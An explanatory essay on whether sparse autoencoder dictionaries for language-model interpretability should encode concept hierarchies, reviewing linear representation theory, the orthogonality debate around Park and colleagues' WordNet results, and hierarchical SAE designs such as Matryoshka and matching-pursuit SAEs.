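# Should interpretability dictionaries use geometries designed for hierarchical data?

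## What a dictionary is, and what makes a set of concepts hierarchical

A large language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds an activation for each token, which is a vector of often several thousand numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what activations contain and how the model uses them. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a long learned list. The list is called a dictionary, and each vector in it is called an atom. In the best cases, an atom corresponds to something a person can name. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, sycophantic phrases and Hebrew script as examples.

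A standard dictionary is a list of atoms. It may contain one for dogs and one for animals, but it doesn't record that a dog is a kind of animal. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some leave the relations between concepts to be worked out after training. Others suspect that omitting these relations damages the atoms themselves, and a few have turned to hyperbolic space and other geometries that suit trees and taxonomies.

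### Why describe activations with directions

The case for writing activations as sums rests on the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its current popularity to a 2022 formulation by Elhage and colleagues: "Neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space." A feature here is any property of the input that we might look for inside the model. Under this hypothesis, the activation for "dog" is roughly the sum of directions for dog, animal, grammar, topic and so on, each scaled by how strongly the property is present.

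How literally to take this claim is unsettled. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, on which all features are directions, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curved arrangements for ages, temperatures and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved activations from the centre of the "Wednesday" cluster towards "Thursday", the model's output probabilities changed smoothly, so the curve affects behaviour. The weak version is consistent with these findings, mostly because a claim about only some features is hard to refute.

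The word "linear" is also ambiguous. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes the claim that each feature has its own one-dimensional direction from the claim that features add and scale as vectors do. An SAE relies on both claims.

A model also seems to hold far more concepts than an activation has dimensions. *Representational Capacity* (2026) cites the millions of interpretable features that researchers extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet, orders of magnitude more than the model's dimension. At most $n$ directions can be mutually perpendicular in $n$ dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that with more than $n$ features, at least two of their directions must therefore overlap. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

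Superposition works because only a few features are present at once. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that if at most $k$ of $m$ features are active on any input, on the order of $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough to store every feature as a direction and read each one back with a linear probe, up to a small error $\epsilon$. A probe for one feature picks up a little interference from every other active feature, but if each overlap is smaller than $\epsilon/k$, the total stays below $\epsilon$. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space overlap this little. Since the required number of dimensions grows only with the logarithm of $m$, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The requirement also grows with the square of $k$, so the scheme depends heavily on sparsity.

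### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE tries to undo superposition. Let $x$ be an activation with $n$ numbers. The encoder turns it into $m$ latents, with $m$ usually much larger than $n$, and the decoder turns the latents back into an approximation of $x$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, d_i .$$

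The atoms $d_i$ are the columns of the decoder matrix. The latent $z_i$ gives the strength with which atom $i$ contributes on this input, and it is active when it is above zero. The function $\sigma$ is what makes most latents zero. In the two common designs, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, set side by side, it works as follows. A ReLU SAE replaces negative scores with zero and adds a penalty on the total size of the latents to the reconstruction error:

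$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} |z_i| .$$

A larger $\lambda$ leads to fewer active latents but a worse reconstruction. A top-k SAE has no penalty and trains on the reconstruction error alone. It keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero, along with any negative scores among the $k$.

Some such pressure is necessary because, with more atoms than dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to write the same activation as a sum. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies the method outside language, also describes rescaling every atom to length one before each training update. Without a constraint like this, training could lower a ReLU SAE's penalty just by making the atoms longer and the latents smaller.

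Nothing in these formulas relates one atom to another. Shuffle the atoms, and the encoder's rows with them, and the loss does not change. This is the sense in which the dictionary is flat. (Geometers also use "flat" for ordinary Euclidean space, which has no curvature. The two senses are independent: one can attach a tree to atoms in Euclidean space, or keep an unstructured list of points in a curved one.)

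### Trees, graphs and orders

Linguists call the "is a kind of" relation hypernymy, so animal is a hypernym of dog. The standard record of these relations for English is WordNet, a lexical database begun at Princeton in 1985. WordNet's chain above "dog", as shown in the documentation for NLTK, a Python toolkit for language processing, runs through canine, carnivore, placental, mammal, vertebrate, chordate and animal to organism, and continues up to "entity". A shortened chain of organism, animal, mammal and dog will serve as a running example.

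On their own, these four form a tree, a structure in which every concept except the topmost has exactly one parent. If two concepts in a tree have anything below them in common, then everything below one of them is also below the other.

WordNet as a whole doesn't follow this rule. Its entry for "dog" has two parents, canine and domestic animal. This makes WordNet a directed acyclic graph, in which a child may have several parents but the arrows from child to parent never form a loop. The path from dog to animal takes seven steps through canine and two through domestic animal.

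A partial order records which concepts lie below which, but not how many steps separate them. Write $a \le b$ for "$a$ is $b$ or a kind of $b$". Every concept satisfies $a \le a$, no two different concepts lie below each other, and the relation passes along chains, so dog $\le$ mammal and mammal $\le$ animal give dog $\le$ animal. Some pairs, such as dog and cat, are not comparable. Following the arrows of any directed acyclic graph gives a partial order. The distinction matters for the choice of geometry because whether dog and animal are two steps apart or seven affects a method that places concepts by their distance in the graph, but not one that encodes only the order.

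"Pet" is harder to place in a hierarchy. SABDA's *Word Study* reproduces the WordNet entry, which defines a pet as "a domesticated animal kept for companionship or amusement" and places it directly under animal. Many dogs are both pets and mammals, but goldfish can be pets and are not mammals, and wolves are mammals but rarely pets. The two categories overlap, and neither contains the other. A concept such as "pet dog" belongs under both, so a tree has to drop one parent or list the concept twice. WordNet avoids the problem by leaving pet out of the ancestors of dog. That is reasonable for a dictionary of word meanings, but it omits a connection between dogs and pets that a language model may well represent.

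Interpretability researchers often use a looser notion of hierarchy than WordNet's. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls one feature the parent of another if it is present whenever the other is. In its main example, "starts with S" is the parent of "is the word *short*", which is a relation based on spelling rather than on kinds of things. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept hierarchy as a directed acyclic graph in which a concept can have several parents. It accepts "tennis racket" below "tennis", although a racket is not a kind of tennis. A dictionary could recover many relations like these and still score badly against WordNet.

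One effect seen when flat dictionaries represent hierarchical concepts is feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace the latent for a general concept as the dictionary grows. For example, a small dictionary may have one latent for mathematics, while a larger one has separate latents for algebra and geometry.

Absorption occurs when a general latent fails to fire on inputs where it should, because a more specific latent supplies its direction instead. In an SAE for Google's Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that fired on most tokens beginning with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word supplied the S direction.

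Splitting can be harmless, since the narrower latents are usually easy to identify. Absorption is more troublesome because the general latent looks reliable but unpredictably fails to activate on some examples of its concept. Chanin and colleagues attribute absorption to the pressure for sparsity.

### Where a geometry can enter

A new geometry for dictionaries could change how atoms combine, the region of activation space where a latent fires, or how the learned atoms are displayed to a reader. A proposal can change one of these without the others, and much of the disagreement arises because people don't say which they mean. For instance, evidence that models add features together as vectors counts against a hyperbolic decoder, but not against a hyperbolic diagram.

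An ordinary SAE adds its atoms together with non-negative weights. Apart from the bias, the possible reconstructions therefore form a cone, as Bhalla and colleagues note, and each atom acts as a direction that can be scaled by any non-negative amount. If the weights also had to sum to one, each reconstruction would be a weighted average. The atoms would then act as points, and the reconstructions would lie in the bounded region those points enclose, their convex hull. Bhalla and colleagues analyse a model of activations that also adds terms, but each term is a point on a curved surface rather than a multiple of one fixed direction. A fully hyperbolic decoder departs further from the standard design because curved space has no ordinary vector addition. Its designer has to supply a substitute, along with a map back to the activations that the language model uses.

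The encoder determines a latent's firing region, the set of activations for which $z_i > 0$. This region matters because researchers usually name a latent by reading the inputs that activate it most strongly. For a ReLU latent, the region is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. If "dog" is to imply "animal", the dog region should lie inside the animal region. But one half-space contains another only if their boundaries are parallel, so the regions of two ReLU latents with different encoder directions never nest across the whole activation space. They can still nest on the activations the model produces, which fill only part of that space.

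In practice, flat dictionaries seldom reproduce a nesting that people would expect. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. They grouped tokens by their opening letters, so that tokens starting with "st" form a subset of those starting with "s", and matched each group to the most selective latent that fired on 70% of it. Of 58,104 nested pairs, only 0.8% kept their nesting, and in 39% the two groups ended up with the same region. More hierarchy appeared when they started from the latents. Where a latent's region lay mostly inside that of another fairly specific latent, the pair was a case of hypernymy 70% of the time (for example, Reuters and CNN under news media). But 87% of latents lay under a very broad one, so the 70% applies only to a minority. The firing patterns of a flat dictionary contain some hierarchy, but it differs from the one people would expect.

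The encoder can also take a different form while the decoder formula stays the same. Hindupur and colleagues built an SAE called SpaDE, whose latents respond to the distance between an activation and a learned prototype point. They tested it on artificial two-dimensional clusters, including one that a straight line could not separate from the rest. For that cluster, ReLU latents reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 as perfect) of at most 0.5, while SpaDE reached 1. However, SpaDE forces its latents to sum to one, which shrinks the set of possible reconstructions from a cone to a hull, so the change affects more than the encoder. The experiments also concentrate on mutually exclusive concepts, unlike dog and animal, which can both apply to the same thing.

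Researchers lay out a dictionary's concepts for display after training it. *Tree SAE* (2026) displays the children of a concept by projecting their vectors onto the few directions in which the data vary most. A hyperbolic layout would use something like the Poincaré disk, a map of the hyperbolic plane onto the inside of a circle. *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations* (2017) places the leaves of a hierarchy near the edge, where distances grow very quickly and there is room for many of them, and notes that two dimensions are enough to represent a single hierarchy. Hyperbolic methods can also use different coordinates for fitting and display. *Inferring Concept Hierarchies from Text Corpora via Hyperbolic Embeddings* (2019) fits its embeddings in the Lorentz model, which is numerically more stable, and uses the Poincaré ball for analysis and pictures. Rearranging the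 atoms of a trained SAE for display changes neither its reconstruction error nor the inputs on which each latent fires, so a tidy disk is weak evidence about the geometry of the underlying model.

There are four positions on these choices. The first is to keep the flat dictionary, on the view that directions in ordinary space can already express hierarchy. Some formal theory supports this view. The second is to keep linear atoms but build parent-child links into training, as *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) and *Tree SAE* do. The third is to use hyperbolic space, whose volume grows exponentially with radius, as the number of nodes in a tree grows with depth. The fourth is to give each concept a region, so that "is a kind of" becomes containment. This can be done with coordinate-by-coordinate inequalities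 between vectors (order embeddings) or with nested boxes, for which *Box Embeddings* (2021) provides an open-source library.

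## The case for keeping flat linear dictionaries

A flat dictionary can express hierarchy without storing links between its atoms. Suppose the vector for mammal is the vector for animal plus something extra, and the vector for dog is the vector for mammal plus something extra again. The activation for "dog" then contains the animal component because it is one of the terms in the sum. On this view, dictionaries don't need a new geometry, because a flat list of atoms can describe activations faithfully and researchers can work out afterwards which atoms belong above which.

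Park, Choe and colleagues state this idea most precisely in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024). They derive a geometric relation between a general concept and a more specific one, then look for it in two language models. The version published at ICLR 2025 adds controls that matter for the main objection to the work and were missing from an earlier workshop version.

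### What a concept vector has to do

The theory concerns the last step of a language model, which turns an activation into probabilities for the next token. Let $\lambda(x)$ be the final activation for a text $x$. Every token $y$ in the vocabulary also has a vector of its own, $\gamma(y)$, known as its unembedding. The model scores each token by a dot product and converts the scores to probabilities:

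$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y'))} .$$

Park and colleagues attach a set of tokens to each concept. The set for mammal includes "dog", "cats" and "Tiger". One concept is subordinate to another if its set is contained in the other's, so the definition captures the order of concepts but not the number of steps between them.

Adding the vector for animal to an activation should make animal words more likely and change nothing else. Park and colleagues require the vector to leave unchanged both concepts that can vary independently of the target, such as the language of the output, and the relative odds of different kinds of animal. If it made "dog" more likely relative to "eagle", it would be partly a mammal vector. An earlier definition by three of the same authors included only the first requirement.

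This requirement is quite restrictive. Adding a vector $\ell$ to the activation changes the log-odds between two tokens by the dot product of $\ell$ with the difference between their unembeddings, regardless of the text. If $\ell$ is the animal vector, that change must be zero for any two animal words, so their unembeddings all have the same dot product with $\ell$. Non-animal words also share a single value. The value for animal words is higher, because adding $\ell$ must make them more likely relative to other words. With a suitable choice of origin, the lower value is zero, and the vector works as a membership test that gives a fixed positive number for animals and zero for everything else. That number also determines the vector's length, which is needed for adding and subtracting concepts to make sense.

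To speak of right angles, one also has to decide how to measure angles, and the model's probabilities leave this open. Multiply the unembeddings by any invertible matrix and the activations by its inverse transpose, and every dot product between the two stays the same, while the angles among the unembeddings change. Park and colleagues pick the transformation that makes independently variable concepts perpendicular, which they call the causal inner product. They estimate it by whitening, which means subtracting the average unembedding and rescaling so that the vectors vary equally in every direction:

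$$g(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\,\bigl(\gamma(y) - \mathbb{E}[\gamma]\bigr).$$

After this step, the direction that adds a concept to an activation and the direction that represents it among the unembeddings coincide. The theorem then follows quickly. The difference between the mammal vector and the animal vector separates mammals from other animals and is zero on everything else. It is therefore a distinction among animals, which the animal vector must leave alone, so the two are perpendicular:

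$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0 .$$

The same holds for any concept and any concept below it. Successive steps down a chain are also perpendicular, so the step from animal to mammal is perpendicular to the step from mammal to dog.

### An example with three numbers

Let the vectors for animal, mammal and dog be $(2,0,0)$, $(2,2,0)$ and $(2,2,2)$. The step from animal to mammal is $(0,2,0)$ and the step from mammal to dog is $(0,0,2)$, and each is perpendicular to the vector it starts from. The table lists four token vectors that satisfy the theory and shows how adding a concept vector to the activation changes each token's score.

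| Token | Token vector | Adding animal | Adding mammal | Adding dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | $(2,2,2)$ | +4 | +8 | +12 |
| cat | $(2,2,-4)$ | +4 | +8 | 0 |
| eagle | $(2,-2,0)$ | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| table | $(0,0,0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the animal vector multiplies the odds of each animal word against "table" by $e^4$, or about 55, and leaves the odds between animals unchanged. Squared distances also add along the chain, with 4 for each step and 8 for both together. This additivity is why a tree fits exactly into flat space when measured by squared distance.

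A flat dictionary with one atom along each axis would describe the dog vector perfectly. The first atom would mean "animal", the second "mammal rather than another animal" and the third "dog rather than another mammal". If the atoms pointed at the whole concepts instead, they would overlap heavily, with a cosine of 0.71 between animal and mammal and 0.82 between mammal and dog. Park and colleagues expect an SAE to have trouble separating such atoms, and they recommend using the differences between concepts instead. They also conclude that interpretability methods should respect the hierarchy of meaning. Their theorem therefore supports linear atoms more clearly than it supports leaving out the links between broader and narrower concepts.

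Recovering the tree later is also difficult because the three difference atoms are all perpendicular to one another, so their geometry doesn't show which belongs above which. One would have to infer the order from their firing patterns, since the mammal atom should fire only when the animal atom does. The whole-concept vectors do encode the order, but partly in their lengths. Projecting mammal onto animal gives the animal vector, while projecting animal onto mammal gives half the mammal vector. An SAE that rescales its atoms to length one loses this length information.

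Trained dictionaries do retain some structure. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, found that SAE features that fire together also cluster in space at a coarse scale, far more than they would if arranged at random. This helps a reader find groups of related features, but it doesn't identify which feature is the parent, because proximity is symmetric.

### The test on WordNet

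Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma-2B, a small Google model with 2,048 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. They used 593 noun and 364 verb synsets, which are WordNet's entries for individual word senses. When a synset had several parents, they used only one, so they tested orthogonality on a tree taken from WordNet's graph.

They estimated each concept vector by linear discriminant analysis, which finds the direction along which the concept's words have a high average relative to their spread. The average along that direction sets the vector's length. Simply averaging the word vectors gave noisier results.

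To check that such concept vectors exist, Park and colleagues fitted each one on 70% of a concept's words and tested it on the other 30%. The theory predicts a score of 1 for members of the concept and 0 for other words. The held-out members scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the unembeddings were shuffled so that each word had another word's vector, the held-out members' scores dropped to about 0. Concept vectors fitted to the real unembeddings therefore generalize to words they were not fitted on. Park and colleagues obtained similar results for most noun concepts in LLaMA-3-8B.

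They also added vectors to the final activations. The direction from plant to animal raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average, but changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06. Two other examples showed the same pattern. Individual mammal–reptile word pairs varied more than the average suggests, with a standard deviation of 1.2. The experiment is also less a test of the model's behaviour than it sounds, because the change in log-odds is the same for every text and can be computed from the unembeddings without running the model.

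The central prediction is that a parent concept's vector is orthogonal to the difference between its child's vector and its own. The cosine between the two was close to zero across the WordNet hierarchy in both models, but it might have been close to zero even if the hierarchy had no effect on the geometry.

### Whether any categories would pass

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random vectors are usually close to perpendicular. The dot product of two random unit vectors in $n$ dimensions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, about 0.02 for Gemma-2B. *The geometry of feelings and nonsense*, an online critique of the workshop version, and its longer successor, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, base their objection on this.

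The critics reran the original code on categories that should not behave like a hierarchy. In their plots, words for joy looked perpendicular to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Made-up categories of unrelated words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", gave similar plots. These categories also reproduced the paper's finding that a set of alternatives such as mammal, bird and fish forms a simplex, a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent with one alternative at each corner. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry* explains that a random vector in a high-dimensional space almost never lies inside the shape spanned by a moderate number of others, so one should expect a simplex by default. An untrained, random unembedding matrix gave the same plots.

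Whitening makes the problem worse because it pushes token vectors towards right angles. If there are at least as many dimensions as tokens, it makes the vectors exactly perpendicular, and the theorem then holds for any grouping of tokens. The critique gives an example with a six-letter vocabulary, where a, b and c are "bleggs" and a alone is a "lant". If a concept's vector is the average of its tokens, the blegg vector is $(a+b+c)/3$ and the step from blegg to lant is $(2a-b-c)/3$. Their dot product is $(2-1-1)/9 = 0$, even though the categories are meaningless. Gemma-2B has about 125 times as many tokens as dimensions, so the exact result doesn't apply, but the critics expect an approximate version to hold.

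Park and colleagues replied, under the original post and in a revised paper, that the emotion plot was made without estimating a vector for joy. With both vectors estimated from the critics' own word lists, the cosine between sadness and joy was 0.22, and the cosine between sadness and the difference of the two vectors was 0.68, whereas a parent and child should give zero. The example is therefore not a counterexample to the theorem. The critics still worried about steering, since a sadness vector that overlaps slightly with joy is an odd choice for making a text less joyful.

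One of the revised paper's two controls replaces each concept's parent with a random concept, which moves the cosine far from zero. Lee and colleagues regard this contrast as largely trivial, and the arithmetic supports them. If a child $c$ and a random parent $r$ are perpendicular and equal in length, the cosine between $c - r$ and $r$ is $-1/\sqrt{2}$, or about −0.71. Any two unrelated vectors of similar length would give roughly this value.

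The shuffled control is more informative. It keeps the WordNet word lists but assigns the vectors to words at random, so it tests nonsense concepts with the same nesting. When Park and colleagues used complete word lists, the shuffled vectors also passed the orthogonality test. They acknowledge this and derive it with what is essentially the blegg calculation with random vectors. The critics were therefore right that, with complete lists, the nesting alone is enough to produce the right angle.

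They then drew a separate 70% sample of words for each concept, so that the child's sample no longer lay inside the parent's. The shuffled cosines fell to about −0.2, while the real ones stayed near zero. A rough calculation shows where −0.2 comes from. Around 30% of the words in the child's sample are now missing from the parent's. If concept vectors are averages of perpendicular word vectors of equal length, and the parent has $r$ times as many words as the child, the expected cosine is

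$$\frac{-0.3}{\sqrt{r - 0.4}},$$

which is −0.24 for $r = 2$ and −0.19 for $r = 3$. Real words avoid this drop because the missing words resemble the ones that remain. The members of a category share a substantial common component, and random lists don't.

The split test therefore answers the claim that the results follow from high dimension alone. It is weaker evidence that the model has a special way of representing hierarchy, since any vectors in which related words cluster at several levels could pass. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) reproduced the pattern with embeddings built only from word statistics. A less prominent result in Park and colleagues' paper is arguably better evidence against the nonsense categories. Siblings such as bird and mammal have similar vectors, and shuffling removes that similarity.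 Nesting cannot explain the similarity, because siblings have few or no words in common. The simplices remain unsurprising despite these results.

The theory still depends on the choice to whiten. Park and colleagues found that the right angles disappear when they only centre the unembeddings. This matters for flat dictionaries because an ordinary SAE measures its reconstruction error in the original coordinates. Muchane and colleagues got no coherent features from their hierarchical SAE when they trained it on unwhitened unembeddings. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) argues that standard SAEs also benefit from whitening. In its two-angle illustration, the sparsest dictionaries recover the true features only after the data are whitened. Whitening may therefore be worthwhile even with a flat dictionary.

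### Writing by addition and reading by linear maps

The theorem applies only to the final layer, whereas researchers usually train SAEs on earlier layers. The design of transformers, the networks behind current language models, gives reason to expect something similar in those earlier layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the existing activation. The next layer begins by rescaling the activation and multiplying it by weight matrices, which means taking dot products with fixed directions. If an early layer has added a vector for animal, a later layer can leave it in place and add a second vector that narrows it to mammal, and every layer after that can detect either concept with a single dot product. The output step also uses dot products. If the model stored concepts in curved coordinates, its later layers would have to undo the curvature with the same linear maps and simple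 nonlinear functions.

This argument implies that linear storage is convenient, but not that it is necessary. Layers apply nonlinear functions after the linear step, so they can combine several dot products and use a circular arrangement, such as one for the days of the week. Lee and colleagues also point out that proofs that the training objective favours linear structure cover only the last layer, yet linear probes and steering tend to work best in the middle layers. Researchers have most often found non-linear arrangements in the last layer. Why this happens is an open problem.

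A representation can also appear non-linear because researchers are looking for the wrong feature. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a disc was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The model did represent the discs linearly, but relative to the player about to move rather than by color. A defender of flat dictionaries can reasonably suspect that some failures to find WordNet's categories have the same cause.

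### Inside the model

The WordNet result does not extend easily to earlier layers. Whitening is justified at the output, where activations are multiplied by unembeddings, and Park and colleagues say their technique works only there. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026), a later study of the output layer, still leaves the geometry of intermediate layers to future research. Park and colleagues' method also needs concepts that correspond to single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) gives an example the method cannot handle, "Babe Ruth" as a kind of baseball player, and instead fits linear maps from a child concept's activation to its parent's at a later layer.

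Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, tested hidden layers on mathematical concepts, where definitions settle which concepts contain which (every abelian group is a group, but not the reverse). Each concept's vector was the average activation on short texts about it, written by a language model, minus the average over all concepts. Using Park and colleagues' estimator, Gangloff did not find the right angle between a parent's vector and the vector from parent to child. The concepts often had names of several tokens and the vectors came from whole texts, so the result failed to extend to a new setting rather than failing to replicate.

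The simpler averages did no better. Texts about closely related structures had similar activations, but a text scored no higher on an ancestor than on an unrelated structure at the same distance. In four models, the ancestor scored higher in 49–55% of comparisons, where chance is 50%.

The models did contain the missing information. Gangloff trained a linear probe to tell true from false statements of the form "x is a c" and tested it on structures left out of training. The hardest false statements named an object that belonged to the structure's parent but not to the structure itself. The probe ranked a true statement above one of these about 85% of the time in a model with 7 billion parameters and 98% in one with 32 billion. The probe used one truth direction for all structures rather than a vector for each concept.

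Gangloff also found that the choice of activations matters. Vectors built from activations on yes-or-no questions, read at the token naming the object, separated members from non-members with scores of 0.82–0.89 on the same scale. Linear methods can therefore recover "is a kind of" relations from hidden layers, but a list of concept vectors may not contain those relations, in which case comparing the vectors would not reveal the tree.

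## The case for linear dictionaries with a built-in tree

Suppose the activation for "corgi" is a dog vector plus a second vector that narrows it down. A flat dictionary can reconstruct the sum but doesn't record which of the two atoms refines the other. A linear dictionary with a built-in tree still adds atoms in ordinary space, but training also orders them from general to specific, and in some designs gives each specific atom a parent. Supporters hope this will make large dictionaries easier to navigate and will reduce absorption by requiring a general latent to keep firing when a more specific one does.

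### Sparse coding on a known tree

The idea predates the interpretability of language models. Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010), in *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, arranged the atoms of a dictionary in a tree and let an atom contribute only if all of its ancestors did. In terms of latents, the rule is

$$z_j \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; z_k \neq 0 \text{ for every ancestor } k \text{ of } j .$$

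In the running example, dog can be active only together with mammal, animal and organism.

To turn this into a penalty, Jenatton and colleagues stated the rule in reverse, so that if an atom is inactive, all its descendants must be inactive too. Each atom defines a group consisting of itself and all its descendants, and the penalty counts the groups that contain at least one active atom. Dog belongs to four groups, its own and those of mammal, animal and organism. The penalty is therefore four whether dog is active alone or with its three ancestors, whereas an ordinary count of active atoms would be one in the first case and four in the second.

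Counts are hard to optimize, so they replaced the count with a convex penalty:

$$\min_{z}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{g} w_g\, \|z_g\| .$$

The columns of $D$ are the atoms, $z_g$ contains the latents in group $g$, and $w_g$ is a positive weight. The size of $z_g$ is either its Euclidean length or its largest absolute value. This penalty tends to set whole groups to zero, which removes entire branches of the tree. Jenatton and colleagues showed that solving the problem takes about as much computation as ordinary sparse coding. They used the penalty to learn dictionaries for image patches and topic hierarchies for text documents.

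The method needs the tree in advance. That is reasonable for wavelets, whose scales already form a tree, but nobody has a tree of the concepts in a language model. WordNet covers only some of those concepts, and the model may organize them differently. Recent SAE designs therefore have to learn the hierarchy along with the atoms, or use a weaker structure than a tree.

### Putting general atoms first

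A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, settles for an order. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, chose a series of dictionary sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$ and required the first $m_1$ atoms to reconstruct the activation without help, then the first $m_2$, and so on. Apart from a term that revives unused latents, the loss is

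$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Bigl\| x - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{j=1}^{m_i} z_j\, d_j \Bigr\|_2^2 .$$

If dog is among the first $m_1$ atoms and corgi comes later, training favors a dog latent that also fires on corgis, because the smallest dictionary contains nothing more specific. If both atoms first appear at the same dictionary size, training no longer favors this, and the pair can behave as in a flat dictionary.

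Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with five nested dictionaries of 2,048 to 65,536 atoms. With an average of 40 active latents per token, the full dictionary explained 70% of the variance in the activations. A flat BatchTopK SAE, which applies the top-k rule to a whole batch instead of to each activation, explained 72%. On the first-letter test for absorption, the Matryoshka SAE had a rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for the flat SAE. It needed an average of one latent per letter, compared with three for the flat SAE, but took about 50% longer to train.

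Some loss of reconstruction quality is expected because the early atoms have to work in five reconstructions at once. The loss also seems to have little effect on the language model's predictions. When more latents were active, Gemma predicted text about as well from the Matryoshka reconstructions as from the flat ones.

The authors also followed individual latents in a small model trained on children's stories. A flat SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In a flat SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a Lily latent and a female-words latent that fired on "Lily".

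The nested loss encourages early atoms to be general, but it doesn't assign a parent to the atom for corgi. The dictionary records only the block in which each atom enters, so the reader still has to find related pairs. The order may also be unstable. Martin-Linares and Ling (2025) point out in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that the nested loss doesn't guarantee the same useful features across training runs or levels of sparsity.

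Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE++*, raise a different problem, which is that an error in a general concept can carry over to specific ones because every larger dictionary reuses the early atoms. They instead train a second SAE alongside the first, using the first one's atoms as its data. The atoms for "truck" and "Jeep" can then both draw on a vehicle atom at the second level. They tested this method on models that process both images and text.

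Matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing, orders the atoms differently. It picks them one at a time for each activation, so the order belongs to the encoding and not to the dictionary. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, built an SAE around it. The encoder starts with the activation (minus a bias) as its residual $r_0$. At each step it selects the atom with the largest dot product with the residual and subtracts that atom's contribution:

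$$j_t = \arg\max_j\, d_j \cdot r_t, \qquad r_{t+1} = r_t - (d_{j_t} \cdot r_t)\, d_{j_t} .$$

The latent is the dot product $d_{j_t} \cdot r_t$. Because atoms have length one, the new residual is exactly perpendicular to the atom just selected, and the reconstruction error never increases. The residual isn't guaranteed to be perpendicular to earlier atoms, but Costa and colleagues found that it was often nearly perpendicular to all of them. This suits Park and colleagues' geometry, in which the step from a concept to a narrower one is perpendicular to the broader concept. After the encoder subtracts the dog component from the representation of a corgi, the remainder should be whatever distinguishes a corgi from other dogs.

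But matching pursuit isn't guaranteed to select dog first. If the dictionary also contains a unit-length atom that points in the same direction as the entire corgi activation, that atom has the largest possible dot product with the activation. The encoder selects it first, the residual drops to zero, and dog never fires. Matching pursuit therefore separates the levels only if training produces atoms for the differences between concepts.

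Costa and colleagues tested a matching-pursuit SAE on synthetic data generated from 20 concepts, with eleven parents, three of which had three children each. A child appeared only with its parent, and each active concept contributed its vector with a random strength. Flat ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption. Matryoshka SAEs avoided it in some runs, but made siblings point away from each other. The matching-pursuit SAE recovered the true vectors and latents exactly when siblings had a correlation of 0 or 0.3, and partly at 0.6. At 0.9 every method did worse, and matching pursuit kept the levels separate but lost similarity between siblings. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the other SAEs had to match the true average of 1.36 active latents, while matching pursuit could keep adding atoms until the residual was small.

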